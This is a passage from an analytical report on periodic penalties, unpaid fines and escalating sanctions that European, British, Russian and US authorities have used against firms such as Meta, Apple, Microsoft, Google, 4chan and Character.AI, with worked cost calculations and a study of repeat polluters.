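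A million kroner was about 0.03% of Meta's daily worldwide revenue, but the ban covered only Norway, so the fine is better compared with Meta's revenue there. If 3 million Norwegians used Meta's services and each brought in $60 a year, Meta would have earned about $490,000 a day in Norway, and the fine would have taken a fifth of it. On these invented figures, Meta would do better to pay the fine only if it expected to lose more than a fifth of its Norwegian revenue by obeying.

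Meta had stronger reasons to change its behavior than the Norwegian fine. The EU's highest court had ruled against its legal justification on July 4, and on August 1, before the daily charge began, Meta said it intended to ask Europeans for consent. Datatilsynet's emergency ban could last only three months, so it asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, to take over. In late October the Board told the Irish regulator to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area. That extended the ban from 5.5 million people to about 450 million, in a region that supplied nearly a quarter of Meta's revenue.

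In November, Meta began offering a subscription as the alternative to tracking. It cost up to €12.99 a month, according to The Current. The Norwegian ban helped bring about the European one, so Norway's regulator achieved more than one would expect from the size of its fine, though the fine itself may have contributed very little.

### Apple pays the maximum in the Netherlands

Apple told ACM on the day of the deadline, January 15, 2022, that it had changed its terms. ACM disagreed because dating apps could only register an "interest" in using another payment system, so the first €5 million penalty fell due. Apple also seemed to be making the apps choose between a different payment system inside the app and a link to one outside, although the order required it to allow both.

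Apple's next terms required dating app developers who wanted to use another payment system to build and submit a completely new app. Existing customers would have had to delete the old app and install the new one. ACM rejected this in February, when the penalties totaled €20 million. Apple revised its terms again on March 27, too late to avoid a tenth penalty, which brought the total to the €50 million cap. In June, after consulting app companies and independent experts, ACM concluded that Apple now complied.

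The weekly charge was about 0.08% of Apple's revenue, and Apple earned the whole €50 million in about 80 minutes. Even so, Apple's choice to pay is odd, because obeying would have cost it so little. Apple still charged dating apps a 27% commission on payments made through other systems, compared with its standard 30%. For an app with annual sales of €10 million, Apple's share would fall from €3 million to €2.7 million. The difference for all Dutch dating apps can hardly have been worth €50 million over ten weeks. Apple was more likely protecting its rule for other kinds of apps and in other countries, which was probably worth far more than anything it earned from the apps in the order.

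The weekly fine also doesn't easily explain the timing of Apple's last revision. Once the fines reached the cap, Apple would have owed nothing more under the existing order, so a firm that considered only the next week's fine would have stopped making concessions. But ACM was warning that it might issue a new order with higher penalties. On March 24, three days before Apple's revision, EU lawmakers had also agreed on the text of the Digital Markets Act, which would apply similar rules to Apple across the EU. Either could have mattered more to Apple than the €50 million.

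ACM had also objected to the commission itself, the part of the terms that earns Apple money. A judge suspended that part of the order in December 2021. The District Court of Rotterdam lifted the suspension in June 2025, refused to refund the €50 million, and gave Apple six weeks to change the commission or face a further €5 million a week, again up to €50 million, according to ACM. ACM then held off because Apple was discussing its fees with the European Commission. In March 2026 it postponed enforcement until six weeks after the Netherlands' highest administrative court rules on Apple's appeal. ACM was nearly certain what Apple was doing, but because it could not or would not start the weekly penalty, it had charged Apple nothing over the commission more than four years after the order.

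### Microsoft pays for 675 days

Microsoft held out longer than Apple, despite much larger penalties. In March 2004 the European Commission fined it €497 million for abusing its dominance and gave it 120 days to disclose, on reasonable terms, how Windows computers communicate with servers, so that rival servers could work with them as well as Microsoft's own did. In November 2005 the Commission decided that Microsoft had not complied and threatened penalties of up to €2 million a day from mid-December.

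Microsoft then produced technical documentation, but it and the Commission disagreed over whether the documents were complete and accurate enough for a programmer to use. The Commission could not tell whether Microsoft had obeyed just by looking, as a regulator can with a cookie banner, so it relied on an outside computer scientist to assess the documents. In July 2006 it charged Microsoft €280.5 million for 187 days, or €1.5 million a day, and raised the maximum for further delay to €3 million a day.

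After Microsoft improved the documents, the dispute moved to their price. Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information, plus 3.87% for a license to its patents. In May 2007, two months after the Commission formally objected, it cut these rates to 0.5% and 0.7%, but only for sales in Europe. On September 17 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the main parts of the 2004 decision. Five weeks later Microsoft offered the information for a single payment of €10,000 and the patents for 0.4% of revenue worldwide, and the Commission accepted.

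In February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft another €899 million for the 488 days during which it had asked too high a price. A court cut this to €860 million in 2012. The daily penalties covered 675 days in all, at roughly 1.5% to 1.8% of Microsoft's revenue, about 20 times the rate Apple faced in the Netherlands.

Even this penalty may have been too small to make obeying cheaper. At the rate for the second period, a year's disobedience cost about $900 million. Microsoft's server and developer-tools business had revenue of about $11 billion in its 2007 financial year, so Microsoft could cover the penalty if withholding the information protected more than about 8% of that revenue. The share needed to break even was higher, because only the profit on the protected revenue would offset the penalty. Microsoft also didn't know what it was paying at the time, because the Commission set each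 amount only after the period had ended.

Microsoft's May 2007 cut is the best evidence that the recurring penalty had some effect, because the company made it while it still had a chance of winning in court. It made the worldwide offer only after it had lost.

### Threats under the Digital Markets Act

The law that EU lawmakers agreed on in March 2022 gave the Commission a stronger version of the penalty it had used against Microsoft. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting tracking, a policy Meta introduced in November 2023. It ordered both companies to comply within 60 days. At the legal maximum of 5% of daily turnover, each day of noncompliance after that could have cost Apple about $54 million and Meta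 about $22 million. At that rate, the daily penalties would have exceeded the original fine after about 11 days for Apple and about ten days for Meta.

Apple announced new terms in June 2025, as the 60 days ran out. It relaxed its rules on linking to outside offers but introduced new charges on the resulting sales. MacTech's *Apple announces lots of changes to comply with the EU's Digital Markets* (2025) lists an initial acquisition fee, a store services fee and, for some apps, a "Core Technology Commission". Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* argues that Apple was still breaking the law, because the Act requires it to allow such links free of charge with few exceptions, but notes that the Commission imposed no periodic penalties.

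On August 18, 2026, almost 16 months after the order, Apple (2026) announced another set of terms, in force from October 1, and said that they resolved its disagreements with the Commission. Apple replaced the acquisition and store services fees with a single commission of 15% on purchases through a link, or 10% for small developers. The two old fees had together come to between 7% and 15%, by Wolters Kluwer's figures. A large developer that had paid €7 in these fees on a €100 purchase now pays €15. One at the top of the old range pays about the same, or less if it also owed the Core Technology Commission. In this part of the terms, Apple changed the structure of its charges more than their level.

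The August terms did more for some apps distributed outside the App Store, which the April 2025 order did not cover. Apple had charged their developers €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, as Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) explains. It now takes 5% of their digital sales instead. An app with 3 million first annual installations and no digital sales would have owed €1 million a year and now owes nothing. With €50 million in digital sales, the same app's bill would rise from €1 million to €2.5 million.

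Developers disagree about whether this will help. Xinhua quotes the head of Aptoide, an alternative app store, calling the announcement one of the most significant changes since the law took effect. Mukherjee reports in *Apple changes fees for alternative app stores in EU* that Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and has fought Apple in court for years, called Apple's commission "junk fees". The European Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor how Apple applied them.

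Meta's case was similar. When the Commission fined it in April 2025, Meta had already replaced the model at issue. Since November 2024 it had offered a free version with less personalized ads, but BEUC (2026), the European federation of consumer organizations, complained that this option came late in the process and that Meta described it in unclear and non-neutral language. The Commission had to assess the new version while penalizing Meta for the old one. Reuters' *Meta to offer choices on personal Facebook and Instagram ads* (2025) reports that the Commission warned Meta in June 2025 of possible daily fines. Under that threat, Meta made what BEUC calls "minor changes".

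In December 2025 Meta committed to letting users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less for more limited personalization. Meta's social networks had not offered such a choice before, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). By March 2026 Meta had offered it to virtually all users in the region, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads, a €200M fine*. The Commission planned to gather evidence on how the new version worked, and heise's *DMA* reports that Meta's commitment did not close the case.

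The Commission may have held back from imposing daily fines on Apple and Meta partly for political reasons. OPB reports that the Commission had missed its own deadline for the April 2025 decisions during a trade war with the United States, whose president had repeatedly complained about EU regulation of American companies. If Apple and Meta thought that daily fines would provoke a trade dispute, they would have taken the threat less seriously, however high the legal maximum.

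There is also a reasonable case for negotiating. Microsoft paid for 675 days before it complied, whereas Meta agreed within eight months of the order to change its product and owed no daily penalties. But a private settlement makes it harder for anyone else to check the result. Wolters Kluwer objects that the Commission has never explained how Meta's new version fixes the problems the Commission identified in its decision, and that without a new decision, users and competitors have nothing to challenge in court.

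Google is the latest company to face the same kind of order. In July 2026 the Commission fined it €890 million for favoring its own services in search results and restricting developers on its app store, and gave it 60 days to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*).

### Comparing the cases

The table expresses each charge as a share of the company's worldwide revenue over the same day or week.

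| Case | Charge | Share of revenue | How long it ran | What the firm did | What else pressed on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Google, 2021–22 | €100,000 a day | 0.02% | No days known | Changed its banner across the EU | €150 million fine, and €100 million a year before |
| France and Meta, 2021–22 | €100,000 a day | 0.03% | No days known | Made refusing easier, also outside France | €60 million fine |
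| Norway and Meta, 2023 | 1 million kroner a day | 0.03% | About 81 days | Introduced a choice between paying and tracking | EU court ruling, then a Europe-wide ban |
| Netherlands and Apple, 2022 | €5 million a week | 0.08% | Ten weeks, to the cap | Offered inadequate terms, then allowed other payment systems | Possible higher order, new EU law |
| Commission and Microsoft, 2005–07 | €1.5 million to €1.8 million a day | 1.5% to 1.8% | 675 days | Improved its documents, then cut its prices | Defeat in court |
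| Commission and Apple, 2025–26 | Threat of up to $54 million a day | Up to 5% | Never began | Replaced its fees twice | €500 million fine, talks over its other terms |
| Commission and Meta, 2025–26 | Threat of up to $22 million a day | Up to 5% | Never began | Made minor changes, then offered a new choice | €200 million fine |

These seven disputes involve four very large companies, and they are well known because the companies resisted or the sums were large. A firm that obeys an order before the deadline gets little attention, so famous cases may make coercive fines look less effective than they are. All four companies also had large businesses in Europe to protect, unlike Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that left a French daily penalty unpaid. Each of the four was also under several pressures at once. The cases can show, for example, that a firm may keep paying until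 the fine reaches its cap, but not how often firms do so.

The only plausible examples of a small daily penalty being enough come from France, and even there the punitive fines probably mattered more. Apple's Dutch case is the clearest example of a firm paying penalties up to the cap. Meta acted in Norway when a much larger ban was coming, and Apple may have done the same in March 2022. Whatever the penalty rate, firms often complied more in form than in substance. Apple's offer to let dating apps register an "interest" is the crudest example, but Microsoft's unusable documents and Apple's 2025 fees also left rivals or developers with much less than the orders had seemed to promise.

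The timing of the firms' responses is better evidence of the orders' effect than the size of those responses. Apple announced changes on the day of its Dutch deadline and again when its 60 days ran out in 2025, and Google announced its new banner around the end of its three months. Regulators chose those dates, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even the largest firms evidently respond to an order with a deadline. It is unknown whether the response would be weaker without a daily charge, because nobody seems to have compared similar orders with and without one.

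The rate of the charge poorly predicts how fast a firm obeyed. France threatened the lowest rate and got a new banner from Google in about four months, while Microsoft paid the highest and took three and a half years to comply. This doesn't mean higher charges are useless, because regulators raise them when a firm resists, as the Commission did with Microsoft, and firms resist most when obeying is expensive. Google gave up some advertising income by adding a reject button, whereas Microsoft had to help its rivals compete for a business worth $11 billion a year.

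## Unpaid fines, appeals and firms out of reach

Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft all had too much business in Europe to ignore an order there. But even such a firm can often put off paying a fine for years, and a firm with nothing in the country may never pay. By September 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator had collected less than 0.5% of the fines it had imposed. By October 2026, the UK's online safety regulator had collected less than 2% of its fines. Companies are contesting nearly all of the Irish total in court and will have to pay if they lose. Most of the firms that owe UK fines operate from overseas, and the regulator may find nothing to seize.

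### From announcement to payment

A firm can usually appeal a regulator's fine, and in some countries it doesn't have to pay during the appeal. A court then confirms, reduces or cancels the fine. If the firm still doesn't pay, the regulator has to find money or property that a court will let it seize.

Each step lowers what the firm can expect to lose. Let f be the fine, s the share of it that the firm expects to survive an appeal, c the chance of collection, t the number of years until payment and r the yearly return the firm earns on its money. The fine then costs the firm, in today's money,

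f × s × c ÷ (1 + r)^t

A hypothetical firm is fined $10 million. It sees a 20% chance that a court will cancel the fine, expects to pay after five years and earns 8% a year on its money.

| What the firm takes into account | Expected cost today |
|---|---|
| The announced fine | $10 million |
| The chance of winning the appeal | $8 million |
| The five-year wait | $5.4 million |
| A 5% chance of collection, if it has no assets in the country | $0.27 million |

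If the breach earned $6 million, the firm would lose $4 million by paying a $10 million fine at once. If it pays only after an appeal and a five-year wait, the breach is profitable, even though the regulator was certain to find it. Legal fees and any interest on the unpaid fine reduce that advantage. A daily penalty can also offset the benefit of delay if it keeps growing while the firm litigates, as Microsoft's did.

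### Ireland's uncollected billions

In Ireland, a data protection fine doesn't become payable until a court confirms it. If the firm doesn't appeal, the regulator must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. If the firm does appeal, the regulator can collect nothing until the appeal ends. After confirmation, the firm has 28 days from the payment notice to pay in full.

The Data Protection Commission publishes the status of each fine in a list called *Fines*. These totals come from adding up the entries for April 2026.

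| Status | Number of fines | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million | 0.5% |
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018.1 million | 99.5% |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.1 million | Under 0.01% |

The Irish regulator had collected most of its fines by number, but very little of their total value. Most of the organizations that paid were public bodies and smaller firms, including local councils, a university and a credit union that owed €5,000. Meta's €17 million fine from March 2022 made up 85% of the money collected, and Meta had appealed the rest of its €2.85 billion in Irish fines. By September 2026, after a new fine on Google, the regulator's fines totaled about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

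Large fines are the most worth appealing. A 5% chance of overturning a €400 million fine is worth €20 million, enough to cover substantial legal fees. Delaying payment also has value. The regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021, and the appeal was still pending in April 2026. If WhatsApp's owner, Meta, earns 8% a year on its money and the court adds no interest, the delay alone has cut the cost of the fine by about 30%. Smaller fines can also be worth contesting. Tinder went to the High Court over an €11 million fine within about five weeks of the decision, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

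Appeals don't always take that long. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the High Court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine in June 2026, 14 months after the decision. But the court told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending TikTok's transfers of data to China, so TikTok won, at least for a time, on the part of the decision that would have changed its conduct.

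Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the regulator will have plenty to seize if the courts confirm the fines. Critics therefore go too far when they cite the €20 million as proof that the fines have no force, as they sometimes do. Still, the law could make firms pay while they appeal. In the Dutch dispute over dating apps, Apple had already paid its €50 million when it asked a court for a refund.

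### Clearview AI: five countries, no payment

Regulators in France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK have fined Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to law enforcement, about €100 million in total, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection*. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues that Clearview has been able to ignore EU decisions because it has no establishment in the EU, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

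Clearview appealed only in the UK. According to CyberInsider, the company neither paid its fines in the other countries nor stopped processing Europeans' data. By October 2025, a ruling on the British regulator's jurisdiction over Clearview had sent the UK case back to a lower tribunal.

Clearview also did not pay France's daily penalty for delay, as the formula predicts. If regulators have almost no chance of collecting, the expected cost of both the original fine and the daily penalty is close to zero, and a fine from another country adds very little.

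On October 28, 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets EU countries create criminal penalties for some breaches, and Austria has done so. If prosecutors take up the case, the managers could face personal liability and possibly prison, according to the CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. A manager who lives in the United States can stay away from Austria, but having to do so is a personal inconvenience that a fine on the company doesn't create.

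### 4chan and the British daily fines

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, websites that British people can visit must protect them from illegal content, and children from pornography. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 plus £100 a day, according to The Record's *UK fines 4chan over noncompliance with Online Safety Act*. The daily fine ran for its full 60 days and came to £6,000, Ofcom later confirmed.

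In March 2026 Ofcom imposed three more fines on 4chan, totaling £520,000. The largest was £450,000 for failing to check visitors' ages, plus £500 a day if 4chan missed an April 2 deadline, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reports that the other two were £50,000 for a missing risk assessment, plus £200 a day for delay, and £20,000 for inadequate terms of service, plus £100 a day for delay.

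All three daily charges had to end by June 1, so the most they could add was 60 × (£500 + £200 + £100) = £48,000, or 9% of the £520,000 in fixed fines. From June 2, continued disobedience cost 4chan nothing more under these decisions. A firm that could afford the fixed fines would be unlikely to comply just to avoid another £48,000, so the daily charges were a weak incentive even if collected in full.

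4chan did not pay. The law firm RPC observed in *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* that the site also appeared not to have made the required changes. When Ofcom renewed its demand, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan had also sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. The court dismissed the case, but its opinion suggested that Ofcom would struggle to collect. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the main passages. Because 4chan says it has no presence or operations abroad, Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment through American courts. Those courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. The court's remarks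 don't bind later courts, and Byrne is not a neutral source, but the remarks give 4chan good reason to think it will never have to pay.

By October 6, 2026, Ofcom had issued 31 fines, worth over £7 million, to 11 providers. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, gives these figures in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee. Griffiths explains that Ofcom began with small, high-risk services, most of them overseas, and expects larger firms to pay more readily. Griffiths adds that some services deliberately set up in places where company registers disclose little.

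Payment is also a poor measure of what the fines achieved. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of Ofcom's testimony that nine of the 11 providers hadn't paid. According to that report, four sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. A site that blocks British users no longer exposes them to the harm that worried Ofcom, but it can lift the block at any time. It is uncertain whether the fines caused the blocking, since the sites may have preferred leaving to building age checks.

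### Google's impossible debt in Russia

If a firm ignores a small daily penalty, a government may make the penalty grow. Russian courts did this to Google until the penalty was too large for the method to work.

The dispute began in 2020, when Tsargrad and RIA FAN, two pro-Kremlin media organizations, sued Google for blocking their YouTube accounts. The courts ordered Google to restore the accounts, and it did not. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the judges then set a penalty of 100,000 roubles a day (about $1,315) that doubled every week. After n weeks, a penalty like this adds up to

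7 × 100,000 × (2^n − 1) roubles

| Weeks of disobedience | Total in roubles | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | $9,200 |
| 10 | 716 million | $9.4 million |
| 20 | 734 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 30 | 752 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

On this schedule, the debt passes $3.8 trillion in the 29th week. That was the market value of Google's parent company in December 2025. Fortune (2024), citing Russian media, describes daily doubling at a later stage, which would make the debt reach that amount sooner. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman admitted he couldn't pronounce the number and called it symbolic.

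In 2022 bailiffs set out to collect a fine of 7.2 billion roubles ($112 million) from Google's Russian subsidiary over banned content. The authorities seized the subsidiary's bank account, and it gave notice that it expected to go bankrupt, Fortune (2022) reported. Google had already stopped selling advertising in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The subsidiary formally went bankrupt in October 2023, and the courts later froze a separate penalty at its level on that date, 91.5 quintillion roubles, or about $1.2 quintillion.

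Once the penalty exceeded everything Russia could seize, further doubling added no pressure. It may even have weakened Google's incentive to comply, because obeying an order does not cancel the penalties already owed. In week 5, when the debt was under $300,000, Google could still have paid it off. By week 30 it would have owed more than it was worth, even if it had restored every account that day. Google also had other reasons for refusing, including American sanctions on some of the account holders, so a gentler schedule might have failed too.

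The debt has still caused Google trouble elsewhere. In December 2025 the liquidator of the Russian subsidiary obtained a temporary freeze on Google assets in France, according to The Star's *Google faces $129 million French asset freeze after Russian ruling, documents show* (2025). The Insider reports a further freeze in Belgium, a similar ruling in South Africa, and attempts in more than ten countries in total. These are protective measures, and the German law firm Noerr considers final enforcement in France "far from guaranteed". But the sums are ordinary, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at most, and Google could actually lose them.

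Google won an order from a federal judge in California barring Tsargrad from enforcing its judgment anywhere in the world. Tsargrad had begun proceedings in nine countries, according to Buxbaum, in *U.S. Court Issues Worldwide Anti-Enforcement Injunction*. The judge found that Tsargrad had obtained the judgment in breach of an agreement about which courts would hear disputes, as Monckton Chambers' *Google LLC Plaintiff v NAO Tsargrad Media, et al Defendants* (2025) explains. On November 5, 2026, a Moscow court made two of Google's American companies and its Irish one liable for the debts of Google's Russian subsidiary, according to Vedomosti's *Google ответит по долгам российского «Гугла» на 91,5 квинтиллиона рублей* (2026). Courts outside Russia will decide whether to enforce that ruling.

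### Firms that cannot pay

A firm within a regulator's reach may also have too little money to pay. In bankruptcy, a fine is usually treated as an unsecured debt. If $40 million remains to cover $200 million of unsecured debts, all of equal rank, a $10 million fine among them brings in $2 million. That money would otherwise go to the other creditors, who may include people the firm has harmed. The shareholders have already lost their investment, so the fine takes nothing more from them.

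Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service popular with teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its filings list possible legal liabilities and "regulatory engagement" among the causes, but its running costs were the larger problem. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A company in that condition may not exist in three years, so it has little reason to worry about a fine due then.

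Several states had been investigating Character.AI over harm to children and had failed to agree on terms with it before the bankruptcy. Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued, in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). So the states' claims were mostly for possible penalties rather than established debts, and any money Kentucky wins will have to come from whatever is left after the bankruptcy. The company listed more than 200 creditors.

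At an auction in December, a buyer called Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a license and some other assets for $20 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash. The two sales would therefore raise about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before damages or penalties.

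The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees at the hearing set for December 7 and 8, the new owner will probably get the chatbots without the old penalties, leaving a fine meant to make the platform safer with a company that no longer runs it.

The states have instead focused on the sale, asking for conditions on any buyer, including proper age checks and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sale contract left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. The company has since said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This may be a response to the states, which had not collected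 any money from the company.

### What gives a regulator a hold on a firm

Fines are easiest to collect from a firm that has money or property in the country. Griffiths describes collection from a firm with British assets as fairly straightforward, because Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send bailiffs. But a government can seize only the assets a firm keeps within its borders. Russia emptied Google's local account once and then had to look for assets abroad.

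Customers give regulators more lasting leverage over a firm, because a firm that wants to keep their business has something to lose every year. That explains why Meta appeals its European fines instead of ignoring them. 4chan evidently values its British visitors much less. Byrne writes that 4chan has already accepted the risk that the UK will block it, though British law doesn't currently let Ofcom seek a block for non-payment alone.

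A government can use a company's staff as leverage even after the company has left the country. In November 2026 a Moscow court ordered the former head of Google's Russian subsidiary to pay the subsidiary about 160 billion roubles (roughly $2 billion), according to CNews' *Экс-главу российского Google оштрафовали на 160 миллиардов* (2026). No individual could pay that, but managers will consider the ruling when foreign companies offer them posts in Moscow. Pressure on individuals works for any government, whatever its demands, which is one reason to be wary of it.

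If a firm has none of these in the country, the regulator depends on foreign courts, which apply their own standards. American judges have been skeptical of both Ofcom's fines and Tsargrad's judgment, though the two demands are very different. Two bills now before the US Congress would go further by letting Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

Even so, firms beyond a regulator's reach often cooperate. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. He has an interest in making his clients look brave, and the platforms that didn't refuse may not have obeyed. But if his count is roughly right, open defiance like 4chan's is rare even among firms that Ofcom would struggle to make pay.

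## Moving from fines to heavier sanctions

When a firm ignores a fine, a government can turn to sanctions that deprive the firm of customers as well as money. Turkey banned local businesses from advertising on Twitter in 2021, and Brazil blocked the same network, by then called X, in 2024. Twitter complied after two months and X after about one. Research on air pollution suggests that small fines achieve far more when repeat offenders face heavier treatment, though the estimated size of that effect relies on a model. But heavier sanctions also help governments enforce unjust orders.

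### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of escalation comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion, which the regulator tries first and uses most, is at the base. Warnings come next, then fines, and at the top the loss of a license or of access to the market. The regulator moves up if a firm keeps breaking the rule and comes back down once the firm cooperates. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement.

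Regulators start with persuasion partly because it costs little and partly because many breaches are mistakes. But heavier sanctions matter even if hardly any firm faces them. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* explains that firms cooperate at the persuasion stage because they can see that the regulator can escalate. The UK's check of 1,000 websites roughly fits this description, since 585 sites failed and only 17 cases reached a preliminary enforcement notice.

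Sanctions between a warning letter and a shutdown make a regulator's threats believable. A regulator with only those two options would rarely shut a firm down, because that would also hurt customers and employees, and firms would know it. Fines give the regulator a penalty it could plausibly impose soon.

Making the heaviest sanctions harsher doesn't always help. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, accepts that violence at the top of the pyramid of sanctions can be counterproductive. Technology regulators don't use violence, but some of their heaviest sanctions, such as blocking a website, also harm the people who use the service.

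### How a small fine can raise the cost of the next breach

Suppose a regulator finds a firm in breach and plans to check again a year later. Fixing the problem would cost the firm $30,000. The regulator could impose the same fine each time, or start with a small fine and impose a much larger one if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by the second check.

| | Equal fines | Escalating fines |
|---|---|---|
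| Fine at the first check | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Fine at the second check, if the breach continues | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of fixing the problem | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cheaper choice after the first check | Pay again | Fix the problem |
| Total fines paid | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The firm owes the first fine whatever it does next, so only the second affects its decision. It saves $10,000 by staying in breach if the fines are equal, but $20,000 by fixing the problem if they escalate. When the firm fixes the problem, the regulator collects an eighth as much money as it would under equal fines.

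A higher fine for a second violation works only if the firm expects to be checked again. If fixing the problem costs $30,000 and the higher fine is $50,000, the firm will fix it when it puts the chance of being checked again and fined above 60%. New York City's hiring-algorithm law allows higher fines for later violations, but the city rarely brings a first case, so firms have little reason to expect a second.

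Escalation can also deter a first breach if the firm worries about slipping up later. Suppose even a careful firm has a 20% chance of an accidental breach next year that the regulator would notice. The fine for that accident would be $5,000 if the firm had a clean record, but $50,000 if it had one earlier breach. Getting caught now therefore costs the firm the $5,000 fine plus $9,000 in expected extra fines next year (0.2 × $45,000), or $14,000 in total. If the firm is sure of being caught, a breach worth $10,000 is no longer profitable, even though the immediate fine is only $5,000.

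A firm that is confident it will comply next year doesn't have to worry about a larger fine for a second breach. It can break the rule once, pay the $5,000 fine and then stop. Escalating fines are therefore a poor way to prevent a breach that does all its damage the first time.

### Repeat polluters in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts have used escalating sanctions for decades. They class a factory or power station as a high priority violator if it has serious or repeated air pollution violations. This status brings more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for repairs, and it ends only when the plant has resolved every outstanding violation.

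*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of penalizing plants more heavily after serious violations. It describes a Texas oil refinery that regulators placed under stricter treatment in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a benzene leak. When the refinery had a minor release in 2012, similar to ones before the leak, regulators doubled the fine because of its stricter status. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and returned to normal treatment in 2013.

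The study covers more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. An earlier version by Blundell and colleagues gives these averages per quarter.

| Status of the plant | Chance of an inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

The table alone can't show whether escalation works. High priority violators may pay more because regulators treat them more harshly or because they commit worse violations. No one randomly assigned plants to different systems of fines either, so the researchers built a model of how plants decide.

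The researchers first measured how regulators in each region and industry treated plants with different records. A plant in violation can invest in pollution control now, or wait and risk more inspections and fines. The researchers estimated the costs of investment, inspections, fines and high priority status that best explained when plants actually invested. They then used those costs to calculate what the same plants would do under a different system.

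In the main simulation of pollution enforcement, regulators fined regular and high-priority violators equally and collected the same total as under escalating fines. Damage from pollution rose by 164%. To keep pollution at its original level without escalation, regulators would have had to raise total fines by 519%.

The effect is this large because repair costs differ between plants and regulators can't tell which plants have high costs. Under escalating fines, a plant with cheap repairs can make them while it is still a regular violator, and one with expensive repairs holds out until it reaches the higher level. If fines are the same at both levels and total no more than before, the plant with expensive repairs may never have enough reason to invest. In the earlier version, the share of plants in high priority status rose from 1.3% to 30%.

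When the researchers assumed instead that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no increase. That assumption fits the data less well, but the gap between the estimates shows how much the headline figure depends on the model.

Besides removing the higher fines, the simulation set the other costs of high priority status to zero. The earlier version estimates that these costs, which may include damage to the plant's reputation, are equivalent to a $10,900 fine every quarter for an average plant. The 164% therefore measures the effect of the whole status, including the label, except for the more frequent inspections of violators, which continued in the simulation.

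Doubling the fines for high priority violators, who already faced the harshest penalties, reduced pollution damage by only about 3%. If a regulator already fines repeated violations more heavily than ordinary ones, that difference may matter much more than a higher maximum fine.

Blundell and colleagues also use a two-period example to show why a regulator might charge nothing at first. If it fines only plants that did not invest in repairs after an earlier violation, and repairs are cheap enough relative to the fine, every plant makes the repairs and avoids the fine. A regulator with an effective threat could therefore report almost no fines.

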